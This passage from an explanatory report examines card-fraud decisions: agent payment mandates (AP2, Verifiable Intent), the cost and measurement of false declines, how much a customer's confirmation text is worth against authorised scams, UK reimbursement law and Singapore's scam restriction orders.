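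AP2 also lets merchants and wallets keep a list of agent providers they trust, and a provider on that list can sign for the customer with its own key. The mandate then proves that the provider reported her approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from her phone, so an issuer would need to know which kind of signature it had received.

### Does the issuer have to honour a mandate?

An issuer can still decline a payment with a valid mandate. The issuer isn't one of the five roles that AP2 assigns duties to, and AP2 lets the agent or wallet share the Payment Mandate with it but doesn't require this. In the protocol's description of a typical purchase, the payment goes as usual to the issuer, which can ask for a 3-D Secure check and makes the final decision to approve or decline. An earlier description of AP2 presented the Payment Mandate as a way to help networks and issuers "assess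 transaction context". A customer could therefore approve a basket with her fingerprint, enter a passcode and still have the payment declined.

There is a case for this, because a mandate proves what the customer agreed to, not that she has the money or that the merchant is honest. But it means signed mandates solve only part of the problem. They specify what a confirmation covers and how long it lasts, and they provide a receipt, but they don't specify which of the issuer's rules the confirmation overrides.

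Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) with Google to give issuers better evidence. It uses a chain of up to three signed records. A credential provider signs the first, which links the customer's identity to her device and lasts about a year. Her device signs the second, which records what she approves. This lasts about 15 minutes if she has confirmed a particular purchase, or from 24 hours to 30 days if she has set limits for an agent. The agent signs the third, which records the final purchase and lasts about five minutes.

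Software can check the amount, payee and merchant against the customer's limits, but details such as colour and size are included only for information. If the customer asks for a racket under $300 from a particular shop, an agent could choose one with the wrong grip size and still pass those checks. Mastercard also leaves disputes out of the specification, so there is no rule in it for who pays if the customer says the racket isn't what she wanted.

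Kaushik is the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passwordless login standards. He sees the two schemes as complementary, with AP2 defining what the customer has allowed and Verifiable Intent providing evidence that an issuer can check when it authorizes the payment. This would address the problem of confirmations that never reach the issuer, but it wouldn't oblige the issuer to approve the payment.

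Visa's clearest public step has been to identify agents. The Straits Times (2026) reported in September that Visa is working with Mastercard and Ant International on common standards for recognising trusted agents. Card networks and digital wallets will keep their own risk controls. It helps an issuer to know that an agent is trustworthy, but the issuer can't infer from this what the customer approved.

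All of this is still at an early stage in late 2026. Google and Mastercard handed their schemes to the FIDO Alliance in April, and PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that a working group would review and develop both. At the same time, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases without the customer present. However, the demonstrations in AP2's documentation use mock payment providers. Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft in April, and Mastercard had said it would build the scheme into its service for agent payments "in the coming months". PayPal has written only that it could add mandate data to its payment messages.

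A separate proposal deals with approvals that cover more than one purchase. If a customer gives an agent a budget of $1,000 and the agent has already spent $700, a company checking a new $400 purchase needs to know about the earlier spending, which isn't recorded in the signature on the original budget. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for shared "Intent Services", where companies could register a customer's approval and look up its current state, and invited comments until 30 September. EMVCo may later update 3-D Secure and create a standard signal that an agent was involved in a payment, but it has committed to neither.

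Several schemes will probably coexist. The trade publication PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a single protocol to win. An issuer must be able to read each scheme's format before it can take account of a customer's approval sent that way. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't currently exchange information about what the customer authorised as a matter of routine. It also reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

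## What do false declines cost, and how well is that known?

When an issuer wrongly declines a payment, it loses a small fee. The shop may lose a sale, and the customer may lose a flight or a hotel room. The issuer makes the decision but often bears the smallest of these losses, which gives it a reason to err toward declining. The total cost of false declines is hard to estimate, and the most widely quoted totals rest on weak evidence.

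### Who bears the cost?

The merchant's bank pays the issuer an interchange fee on each card payment. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) assume that this fee is 1.75% and that half of all wrongly declined payments go through on a second try. The issuer loses the fee on the other half. On those assumptions, wrongly declining Mr T's £543 payment costs the issuer an average of £543 × 0.5 × 1.75%, or about £4.75. Approving the payment could cost it £543 if a thief had made it, so declining would be cheaper even if the chance of fraud were only 1 in 100.

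The expected loss depends on the assumption about second tries. If the fraud system ignores the customer's confirmation and every retry fails, it doubles to £9.50, which is still very little.

The real figures vary by card. On US debit cards from large banks, the basic fee cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the payment, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The fee on the $600 camera would be about 51 cents, compared with $10.50 at 1.75%. In 2023 these banks absorbed 28.3% of debit fraud losses, while merchants absorbed 49.9% and cardholders 21.8%. At that share, the bank would lose about $170 if the camera payment were fraudulent, which is still more than 300 times the fee.

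The issuer loses far more if the customer stops using the card. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports research by Fiserv, which provides card services to banks. Among cards with two or more false declines, the number of active cards fell 20% and monthly spending fell 15%. These cards had initially averaged about $2,100 a month in spending, compared with $850 for cards with no false declines. People who use a card heavily give the fraud system more chances to make a mistake, so false declines tend to affect an issuer's best customers. At a 1.75% fee, a card with $2,100 of monthly spending earns the issuer about $440 a year. An issuer that counts only the fee on the declined payment will therefore decline too many payments.

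Fiserv had a commercial interest here because it was selling an app that alerts cardholders to every payment. Some of the cards may also have fallen out of use for other reasons, such as being replaced after a data breach. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) similarly reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines, but this figure appears to count declines of every kind.

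The merchant loses its profit on the sale rather than the full price, because it still has the camera. It loses nothing if the customer pays with another card, but much more if she never comes back. The merchant can't overrule the issuer, although many merchants also run their own fraud filters, which cause some false declines.

Cardholders bear costs that hardly appear in anyone's accounts. Some customers in the ombudsman cases had to rebook at a higher price and never got the difference back. An issuer notices such losses mainly when a customer complains and wins. A £100 award costs the issuer as much as the fees it would expect to lose on about 21 payments like Mr T's.

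UK bank transfers show how liability affects caution. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised scams, in which a fraudster tricks the account holder into making the payment, up to £85,000. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), carried out for the payments regulator, found that this rule was a significant reason for banks to tighten their controls. Scam losses fell by about £73 million a year. The evaluation concluded that the quantified benefits exceeded the quantified costs, but it assessed the extra friction for customers through interviews and did not count the genuine payments stopped. Payment Expert (2026) reports a survey by a UK cryptocurrency trade body that suggests greater disruption, with banks blocking or delaying about 40% of crypto transactions and 35% of affected customers changing banks. The trade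 body has an interest in reporting a high number, and some of those blocks were probably deliberate policy or stopped real scams.

### The MIT and BBVA study

Wedge and colleagues, from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, tested whether a better model could reduce false declines. BBVA gave them about 900 million card transactions covering roughly three years, along with its fraud reports. They matched 111,897 of the reports to individual transactions.

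BBVA's existing system used only details of the payment itself, such as its amount, country and type of merchant. The researchers added the card's history. Their software automatically combined simple calculations to work out facts such as the card's average payment, the number of countries it had been used in, and the usual time of day for its purchases. These facts help distinguish a $600 payment at 3 a.m. that is normal for a card from one that is unusual. The researchers used more than 230 facts about each payment to train a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100.

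They trained it on 2.663 million payments and tested it on a separate 1.852 million. They used another 326,000 to set the threshold for flagging a payment, aiming to catch at least 89% of frauds. They calculated the costs using the 50% and 1.75% assumptions for false positives and counted the full amount of every missed fraud as a loss to the issuer.

| System | False positives | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
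|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, adjusted for amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

At first the new model cut false positives by 81% but cost more overall. It missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's system, but they were much larger. The researchers then multiplied each payment's risk by its amount to make the model stricter with large payments. This gave the headline result of 54% fewer false positives and a saving of about €190,000. Even so, nearly four in five of the payments it flagged were genuine.

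The choice between the two thresholds depends heavily on the assumed cost of a false positive. In this calculation, each euro of wrongly declined payments costs the issuer 0.875 cents. If it cost more than about 3.4 cents, the first threshold would have been cheaper, and it would have flagged about 80,000 fewer genuine payments. The cost passes 3.4 cents if we also count the losses of shops that make a 10% profit on each sale and assume they lose just over a quarter of the wrongly declined sales. The cheapest threshold for the issuer could therefore easily be the more expensive one for everybody combined.

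The test also used only cards with at least one fraudulent payment. About 1 in 43 payments on these cards was fraudulent, compared with roughly 1 in 7,000 in the full data. On ordinary cards, a much larger share of alerts would be false, for the reason given in the first section. The researchers hadn't tried the model on live payments but listed that as a next step. They did show that it would be practical to run, since it still saved about €123,000 when each card's history was updated only once every 35 days.

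Later models have improved on the systems they replaced, but their developers rarely publish the number of false declines. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new model on eBay payments from April to July 2026. With both systems set to catch 80% of fraud by value, fraud made up 55% of the money the new model blocked, compared with 47% for eBay's existing system. The other 45% of the money the new model blocked still belonged to genuine customers. The results also vary a lot over time. Fraud made up 61% of the money the existing system blocked in April, but only 19% in May.

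Card networks and payment companies are now building large general models trained on huge numbers of payments. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (2025), improved a performance score by 111% relative to Visa's deployed system, but this figure can't be converted into false declines avoided. Ant International's *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) goes beyond the BBVA model by combining a customer's history with connections between accounts.

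### Where the $118 billion comes from

The most repeated figures on false declines come from one American research firm, Javelin Strategy & Research. Its report *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) estimated that 15% of US cardholders had at least one payment wrongly declined in the past year, for a total of almost $118 billion. It also found that 39% of those cardholders abandoned the card afterwards.

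Javelin surveyed 3,200 adults. If 15% of them had been wrongly declined, the 39% figure is based on at most about 480 people, which gives it a margin of error of more than four percentage points. These people were also reporting their own impressions, and cardholders often don't know whether the bank suspected fraud or the payment failed for some other reason.

The $118 billion estimate seems less reliable. Javelin says only that its analysts produced a "market sizing". Digital Transactions, a trade publication, put the number of people affected at 33 million, which works out at almost $3,600 of declined payments each. That is about a third of the yearly spending on a card without false declines in Fiserv's data, which was about $10,200. This share seems high, though it might be possible if Javelin counted every attempt at the same purchase.

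People also misdescribe the figure. Javelin presented it as the value of declined payments, but Digital Transactions called it "lost sales for merchants" and compared it with $9 billion of actual card fraud. Many customers whose payments were declined presumably tried again or used another card. If half the payments eventually went through, as Wedge and colleagues assume, lost sales would be $59 billion and lost profit a fraction of that.

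Javelin's later estimate, which gets much less attention, was that false declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017, less than half the earlier figure (Marchini 2018, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*). The surveys had margins of error below two percentage points, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. False declines may have become less common, but I would not infer a trend from these two figures, because the first was a share of cardholders and the second a share of consumers, and Javelin may have asked different questions.

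### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The recent totals are larger and inconsistent. SEON's *False Declines* puts the global cost at $213 billion in 2025, rising to $297 billion by 2029, without naming a source. PNC, a US bank, repeats a figure of $443 billion a year. Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025) relays a claim by Chargebacks911 that fraud filters can block 75 times more legitimate revenue than fraud. SEON sells fraud detection and Chargebacks911 sells services for handling disputed payments, so both benefit if merchants think their current filters are bad.

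| Source of the estimate | False declines | Fraud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin Strategy & Research, US, 2015 | $118 billion | $9 billion | 13 to 1 |
| SEON, global, 2025 | $213 billion | $56 billion | 4 to 1 |
| PNC, global, per year | $443 billion | About $6 billion, from the ratio | Nearly 70 to 1 |
| Chargebacks911, in Crowdfund Insider | Not given | Not given | 75 to 1 |

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. PNC includes payments that fail because the card details are out of date, which has nothing to do with suspected fraud. PaymentsJournal reports an estimate by the consultancy CMSPI that one in five online rejections is a false positive. Wedge and colleagues quote a Javelin figure that only one in five payments declared fraudulent really is. Both could be true, because CMSPI's denominator includes payments rejected for insufficient funds. CMSPI's estimate of $30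 billion in lost US online sales for 2020 also covers insufficient funds and technical errors, according to American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online*.

The Merchant Risk Council, a merchant association, provides somewhat better data. It surveyed 1,278 merchant professionals in late 2025 for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). About 65% estimated that they wrongly reject between 2% and 10% of online orders. Among large merchants, 41% of the association's members estimated a rate below 2%, while 44% of non-members estimated one above 5%. These figures are merchants' guesses about their own mistakes, and two sellers of payment and fraud services, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, paid for part of the research.

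More merchants chose 2–5% than a year earlier and fewer chose a lower rate, so the report concludes that false positives "may" be rising. Visa wrote in a blog post about the same survey that they "continue to rise". The survey's mix of countries had also changed, with more merchants from Europe and Latin America, which could account for some of the difference. Mastercard, which sells AI fraud tools, reports that 83% of respondents to its own survey said AI had significantly reduced false positives in the past year.

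Official bodies measure fraud much more carefully than false declines. The Federal Reserve collects data from 166 large debit card issuers and puts fraud losses in 2023 at $17.63 per $10,000 spent. The Kansas City Fed breaks the losses down by network, type of purchase and who bore them. Neither counts false declines. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade association, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. That figure doesn't show how many genuine payments the banks also stopped, and it depends on someone's judgment about which blocked payments were fraudulent.

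### Why nobody can simply count them

If the issuer approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually notices and disputes it. This creates a chargeback, a demand to return the money, and the issuer learns that it made a mistake. If the issuer declines a genuine payment, no money moves, so there is nothing to dispute. The customer may pay some other way and never mention it, leaving the issuer unaware of the false decline.

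Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that this also affects how companies train their models. A company only suspects that a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so it can't properly label the payment as fraud. But according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), companies commonly do so anyway.

In the first section's example, a system flags 400 payments, of which 320 are genuine. If the bank records all 400 as fraud, the system's precision appears to be 100% when it is 20%. The next model is then trained on 320 genuine payments labelled as fraud, and will tend to flag similar payments again. Leaving out the blocked payments avoids these false labels, but the model then learns only from payments that the old system approved. Qu and colleagues' training data from eBay contained 2.06 million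 approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes.

### How to estimate the errors anyway

The cleanest method is to approve a small random share of the payments that the system wants to decline and see which are later disputed. Tax and colleagues call this a control group. The drawback is that it deliberately lets fraud through. If an issuer released 20 of the 400 flagged payments, it would expect about four frauds but could easily get one or seven, so it would learn little about its precision. Releasing 1,000 such payments would let it estimate its precision to within about 2.5 percentage points, but roughly 200 of them would be fraudulent.

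An issuer could save money by releasing mostly small payments, but then it would learn mostly about small payments. If every payment has some chance of release, the issuer can correct for this by counting each released payment that had a 1 in 50 chance as 50 payments. This removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable, because one unusual payment can shift it a lot. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar approach for insurance claims, in which investigators check the most suspicious claims often but not always, and the least suspicious ones occasionally.

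Even then, disputes are an imperfect test, because they can take weeks to arrive and some are dishonest. Merchants in the Visa survey believed that 17% of fraud disputes came from customers abusing the process.

Issuers can also track what happens after a decline. If the customer soon makes the same purchase with the same card and never disputes it, the first attempt was probably genuine. This method costs almost nothing, but it misses customers who gave up or used another bank's card, and those cases cost the issuer most. A merchant can see when a customer switches cards, but thieves also try several cards in a row. In a case like Mr T's, where the retries apparently never reached the bank, the issuer would wrongly conclude that he had lost interest.

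Another option is to use a newer model to classify the payments that an older one blocked. Qu and colleagues did this at eBay. At the 80% setting, this method raised the fraudulent share of blocked money by 4.7 percentage points compared with training on approved payments alone. They warn against treating the new model's classifications as the truth, because it may make the same mistakes as the old one.

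The customer's answer to a fraud text is the most direct evidence of whether a decline was false, and it arrives within minutes. The bank has already paid to send the text, and it can add a yes to its training data as a probable false decline and a no as a probable fraud.

The bias comes from who answers. Suppose 60% of the 320 genuine customers reply yes, which gives 192 confirmations. If the bank treats everyone else as a fraud, it will conclude that 48% of its flagged payments were genuine, when the true figure is 80%. Ignoring the people who didn't reply gives the right answer only if genuine customers and fraud victims are equally likely to respond, and a victim who sees a strange $600 payment may well answer faster. Some yeses are also wrong, because a thief has the phone or a scammer has persuaded the customer that the payment is safe. A bank can reduce these errors by phoning a random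 sample of the people who didn't answer and checking later whether anyone disputed the payments that customers confirmed. SEON similarly suggests that merchants contact a sample of the customers they turned away.

None of this works if the bank discards the answers. A bypass record can get the retry through, but unless the bank also keeps the answer and links it to the original decline, it may train its next model with that payment labelled as fraud. Mr T's "Y" was worth perhaps £4.75 to Santander as a rescued payment, but it could also have helped the bank avoid declining similar customers if the bank had used it to label the decline as a mistake.

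## When should a customer's yes not be enough?

A customer's reply to a fraud text is good evidence of whether a thief has used her card number, because she knows whether she made the payment. In an authorised scam, though, a fraudster has talked her into making the payment herself, so she will truthfully say yes and the bank will learn almost nothing about whether the payment is safe.

### What a yes does to the odds

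The figures here are illustrative. Of the first section's 400 flagged payments, 80 are fraudulent and 320 are genuine, so the chance of fraud is 20% before anyone replies. If 95% of the genuine customers say yes, that gives 304 confirmations.

If thieves with stolen card numbers committed all 80 frauds, few will get a yes, because the bank texts the real customer's phone. Suppose 2% do, perhaps because the thief has also taken over the customer's phone number or the customer tapped the wrong reply. If all 80 are authorised scams instead, most of the customers will confirm them, say 90%.

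| | Stolen card numbers | Authorised scams |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among the 400 flagged payments | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that a fraud produces a yes | 2% | 90% |
| Frauds confirmed | 1.6 | 72 |
| Genuine payments confirmed | 304 | 304 |
| Chance of fraud after a yes | 0.5% | 19% |

The last row is the number of fraudulent payments that customers confirmed divided by all the payments they confirmed, which is 1.6 out of 305.6 for stolen card numbers and 72 out of 376 for scams. A yes cuts the risk of fraud from 20% to about 0.5% if the danger is a stolen card number, but only to about 19% if it is a scam.

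The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A yes multiplies the odds of fraud, which start at 1 to 4, by the share of fraud cases that produce a yes divided by the share of genuine customers who say yes. That multiplier is 0.02/0.95, or about 0.02, for stolen cards and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for scams. A yes barely lowers the odds of a scam because deceived customers say yes almost as often as genuine ones.

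A real batch of alerts would contain both stolen-card fraud and scams. With 70 stolen cards and 10 scams, the bank would expect 1.4 false confirmations from thieves and 9 from deceived customers, and 3.3% of confirmed transactions would be fraudulent. Scams would make up one in eight of all the frauds but 87% of the confirmed ones. A bank that accepted every yes would stop nearly all the stolen-card fraud but only about one in ten scams.

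### How low does the risk have to be?

The first section's comparison of expected costs for the $600 camera also gives a general limit on the chance of fraud. Let p be the chance of fraud after the customer's reply, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and C the cost of wrongly declining a genuine payment. Approving is cheaper when p × L is less than (1 − p) × C, which means p is below C/(C + L).

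By the previous section's estimate, wrongly declining Mr T's £543 payment loses the issuer about £4.75 on average, so the limit is 4.75/547.75, or about 0.9%. If C is £50, to allow for the customer's trouble and the chance that they stop using the card, the limit rises to about 8.4%.

| Frauds among the flagged payments | Chance of fraud after a yes | Decision if C is £4.75 | Decision if C is £50 |
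|---|---|---|---|
| 80 stolen cards | 0.5% | Approve | Approve |
| 70 stolen cards and 10 scams | 3.3% | Decline | Approve |
| 80 scams | 19% | Decline | Decline |

In the middle row, an issuer that counts only its lost fees would turn away customers who have confirmed their payments, even though about 97% of them are genuine. Some customers lose far more than £50. The Halifax customer whose family holiday cost over £8,000 paid £997.71 extra to rebook it, and setting C to that amount gives a limit of about 11%.

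L also depends on who bears the loss. If a scam victim bears all of it, a bank that counts only its own money has an L close to zero and can accept almost any yes.

A user can lift a soft block by confirming clearly enough, but no confirmation from the user can lift a hard block. Based on these figures, a block for a suspected stolen card should be soft. Lifting a block for a suspected scam needs more than the customer's yes, but the block doesn't have to be permanent.

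### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares approving a payment now with declining it. A card issuer has few other choices because it must answer within seconds, but a bank can hold a transfer while it investigates. In the scam example, with 376 confirmed payments of £543 each and C at £50, approving them all would lose £39,096 to fraud, and declining them all would cost genuine customers £15,200. If the bank instead held every payment for a day, at a cost of £10 to each genuine customer, and the delay led three-quarters of the deceived customers to change their minds, the total cost would fall to £12,814. Holding the payments is the cheapest option as long as more than about 69% of the deceived customers change their minds.

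Repeated attempts weaken a confirmation. If a thief has a 2% chance of a yes each time and can trigger ten questions, his chance of getting at least one yes is about 18%. The chance of fraud after a yes then rises from 0.5% to 4.6%. Ten answers from the same customer wouldn't be independent, though. She might phone the bank after the second question, or press yes at midnight to stop the messages. Either way, the bank should give less weight to a yes that follows several noes or silences than to one that comes straight away.

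Always releasing a payment after a yes also gives thieves more reason to take over phone numbers or to call customers and talk them into replying. With C at £4.75, the stolen-card yes is no longer enough once thieves can obtain one 3.3% of the time instead of 2%. With C at £50, they would have to succeed about 35% of the time. An issuer that assigns a very low cost to false declines therefore has to monitor closely how often thieves obtain a yes, and the rate it measured last year may already be out of date.

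### Scanning the card

The bank can also ask for better evidence. Din, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Doing good by fighting fraud*, tested a check that is hard to pass with only a stolen card number. With their system, Daredevil, the customer scans both sides of the card with a phone camera. Software on the phone reads the number and looks for signs that the "card" is a picture on a screen or a piece of paper. It also checks whether the design fits the number, so a Wells Fargo number beside another bank's logo counts as a fake. A server then makes the final decision.

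A large international app used Daredevil for three months to check 12,474 payments that the app had flagged as suspicious. Daredevil passed 7,612 of them and blocked the other 4,862. Of the payments it passed, 12 (0.16%) led to chargebacks. That is well under the 0.9% limit for a £543 payment, so even an issuer that counted only its lost fees could approve a customer who passed. The true fraud rate may be somewhat higher, because some victims never notice or report a fraudulent charge.

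Din and colleagues call 0.16% the false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of all frauds a system misses. Nobody knows how many of the 12,474 payments were fraudulent, so that share can't be calculated.

The false positive rate is missing too, because the researchers couldn't tell from the app how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were genuine. Almost none of them would be if about 39% of the flagged payments were fraudulent. If only 20% were, as in the example above, Daredevil blocked roughly 2,380 genuine payments, or 24% of all the genuine ones it checked. A bank would want to know which estimate is closer before adopting Daredevil.

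In a laboratory test, four of the researchers scanned 105 real cards 310 times in total, and Daredevil wrongly flagged seven scans, or about 2%. Six of the seven cards passed when scanned again. But the researchers knew how to use their own scanner. When ordinary people used the same card reader to add a card to an app, it failed to read the number for about 12% of Android users and 62% of those with the slowest phones. Slow phones probably don't explain most of the blocks in the field test, because the phones that failed ran at about the same speed as those that passed. Several of the researchers worked for Bouncer Technologies, which funded the study.

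Daredevil's designers assumed that the criminal has the card's details but not the card. A deceived customer has the card, so she will pass the scan as easily as she answers the text.

### Customers who confirm their own scams

Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* draws on 2022 interviews with 20 people in the UK who had each lost at least £500 through bank transfers. Ruth, who lost £9,000, took a call from a man who said that he worked in her bank's fraud department and that her money was in danger. When she asked how she could know he was genuine, he listed her recent purchases. He then talked her through the payment, telling her what each screen would show before it appeared. Just before the bank's fraud warning came up, he said something like "this warning is going to come up now. We need to override that." Because he had predicted it, the warning probably made him more believable.

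Another victim, Aliyah, sent £1,000 in instalments, which kept her under her bank's transfer limits. The scammer told her he would remove the bank's warning before the next instalment. The bank didn't show the warning for repeat payments to the same person, so she took its absence as proof that he controlled her account. A bypass record can do similar damage in a scam, because the customer's first yes makes later payments easier.

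Questions from staff don't always work either. Susan thought she was sending £2,200 to her daughter. She recalled a cashier asking whether she was sure it was genuine, and she was. Everyone Which? interviewed had paid, so their stories can't show how many customers a warning or a cashier stopped.

*Why scams still succeed* (2026), a report by the Australian bank CommBank, surveyed 3,157 people in January 2026. Of the scam victims among them, 30% said they had suspected a scam but went ahead anyway, and 87% had made no independent check before they realised it was a scam. Participants also judged whether mock investment adverts were scams and were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A bank has some interest in presenting scams as something customers can stop, and people may remember doubts that they didn't have at the time.

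Judging by the 30% figure, a well-timed question might help. But if every one of those doubters answered no, 70% of deceived customers would still say yes, down from 90%. The chance of fraud after a yes in the example would fall from 19% to about 16%, still far above the limit.

Banks can ask better questions, such as who suggested the payment and whether anyone has told the customer what to say, but scammers prepare for these too. Goh Pei Ming, a Singaporean minister, described scammers coaching victims on what to tell bank staff (Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). More useful evidence then has to come from another source, such as the account about to receive the money. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports a trial in which police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For each account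 the police shared, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. A customer knows better than the bank whether she made a card payment, but she can't know whether the account she is paying is linked to scams, and the bank may.

Victims in Singapore reported losing about S$411 million to scams in the first half of 2026, and in 80.8% of cases they made the transfers themselves. Police and their partners estimate that they prevented another S$127 million in losses by intervening with victims. Persuasion often works, then, but banks and police still have to decide what to do when a victim insists on paying.

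### The bank's duty to pay

English law starts from the position that customers decide what to do with their own money. In the leading case, a fraudster persuaded Mr and Mrs Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), by the law firm Wedlake Bell, a police officer visited them at home and warned them that it was a fraud. Mrs Philipp still went to a branch of Barclays and authorised the transfers.

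She later argued that Barclays should have protected her from her own instruction. She relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case about a bank and a company. Under that duty, according to Linklaters' *The Supreme Court refuses to extend Quincecare duty of care*, a bank shouldn't carry out instructions from a customer's agent, such as a company director, if it reasonably believes that the agent is defrauding the customer. In *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the duty applies when no agent is involved and, if not, whether to extend it to cover scams like this one.

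On 12 July 2023 the court unanimously decided both points for Barclays. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank must carry out the payments its customer has authorised if her account is in credit. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes his next sentence, "This duty is strict." When a company's dishonest director gives the instruction, the bank has reason to doubt that the company wants the payment, much as it might doubt a payment made with a stolen card. Mrs Philipp was scammed, and she did want the payment when she gave the instruction, because of what the fraudster had told her.

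Barclays had no duty to question her yes, but it might have had to act quickly once she withdrew it. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the court left her one claim, that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the money after the fraud came to light.

### Reimbursement and delay in the UK

The ruling didn't settle who should bear the loss, and Parliament and regulators could still give banks other duties. Two sets of rules that took effect in October 2024 changed what accepting a customer's yes can cost a bank and how long the bank has to question it.

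The Payment Systems Regulator's reimbursement rules cap refunds at £85,000 and split the cost equally between the customer's bank and the recipient's bank. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a warning that this particular payment was probably a scam. The bank has to prove the negligence, and a warning that every customer sees isn't enough. It also can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. So a victim who confirmed the payment, even after a warning, can often get her money back.

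If her bank has to refund half of a £543 loss, L is £271.50. With C at £50, the bank should then approve the payment only when the chance of fraud is below about 16%. The 19% risk in the scam example is above that limit, so the bank now has its own financial reason to doubt her.

The rules cover transfers within the UK but not card payments or transfers abroad, so they wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp. Even for a domestic transfer of £700,000, the maximum refund would be about an eighth of the loss.

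The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 give UK banks more time to check suspicious transfers. A bank normally has to get a transfer to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. It can now take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the instruction resulted from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and if it needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes her. Her yes doesn't automatically end the delay. The next section covers customers' disputes over blocked transfers.

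A four-day delay would have been long enough for Ruth to discover the scam. The scammer had told her she had an appointment at her branch on the Monday, but when she arrived there wasn't one. The same delay would have made little difference to a 64-year-old woman in Singapore who spent about two years sending money to a man she had met online and hoped to marry.

### Singapore's restriction orders

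That woman's story comes from *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a speech in which a minister asked Parliament to let police override such a customer. The man claimed to be working on an offshore oil rig. The woman's family and the police told her it was a scam, but she kept paying and lost about S$400,000 before the police convinced her. In another case, a 33-year-old man lost S$200,000 to a fake investment. He didn't believe his banks or the police, and he tried to borrow more from his parents. At the time, neither the banks nor the police had the legal power to stop these payments.

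Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, the police can issue a restriction order to make banks stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit. The Act came into force on 1 July 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025). By default the order goes to the country's seven most important banks, so the customer can't simply switch from one to another.

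The *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (LawPlayer, 2025) sets two conditions for an order. An officer must have reason to believe that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, considering how long the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk. The government says it will use orders only after other efforts have failed. For example, Sun said the police may not need an order if a victim agrees to let a trusted sibling watch over a joint account.

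| | What the Act allows |
|---|---|
| Length | Up to 30 days |
| Renewal | Up to five extensions of 30 days each, so 180 days in total |
| Early end | An officer can cancel the order at any time |
| Access to money | The person can apply to the police for a withdrawal or transfer |
| Appeal | To the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final |
| During an appeal | The order stays in force unless the Commissioner directs otherwise |

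In her closing speech, Sun said that the director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy director if the director is away, would approve each order. People under an order can ask for a fixed sum for living expenses and have to show proof, such as a medical or rent bill, if they need more. They can support an appeal with evidence that the other party is legitimate or that they have accepted other safeguards.

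The police have used the power much less than the government expected. Sun forecast five to ten orders a month. By 15 February 2026, after seven and a half months, there had been 12, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. Nine orders were still in force, one had ended because officers thought the person was no longer at risk, and two had expired at the 180-day maximum. The ministry didn't say whether the people under the two expired orders went on to pay the scammers.

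The orders also restrict more than the government wanted. It had considered letting regular bill payments continue, but the banks said this would require major system changes. In March 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said it had decided not to prioritise a more gradual version. A person under an order therefore has to ask the police for help with even an ordinary utility bill. An order also covers joint accounts, so it can restrict a spouse who hasn't spoken to any scammer, although the police can give the spouse access to money too.

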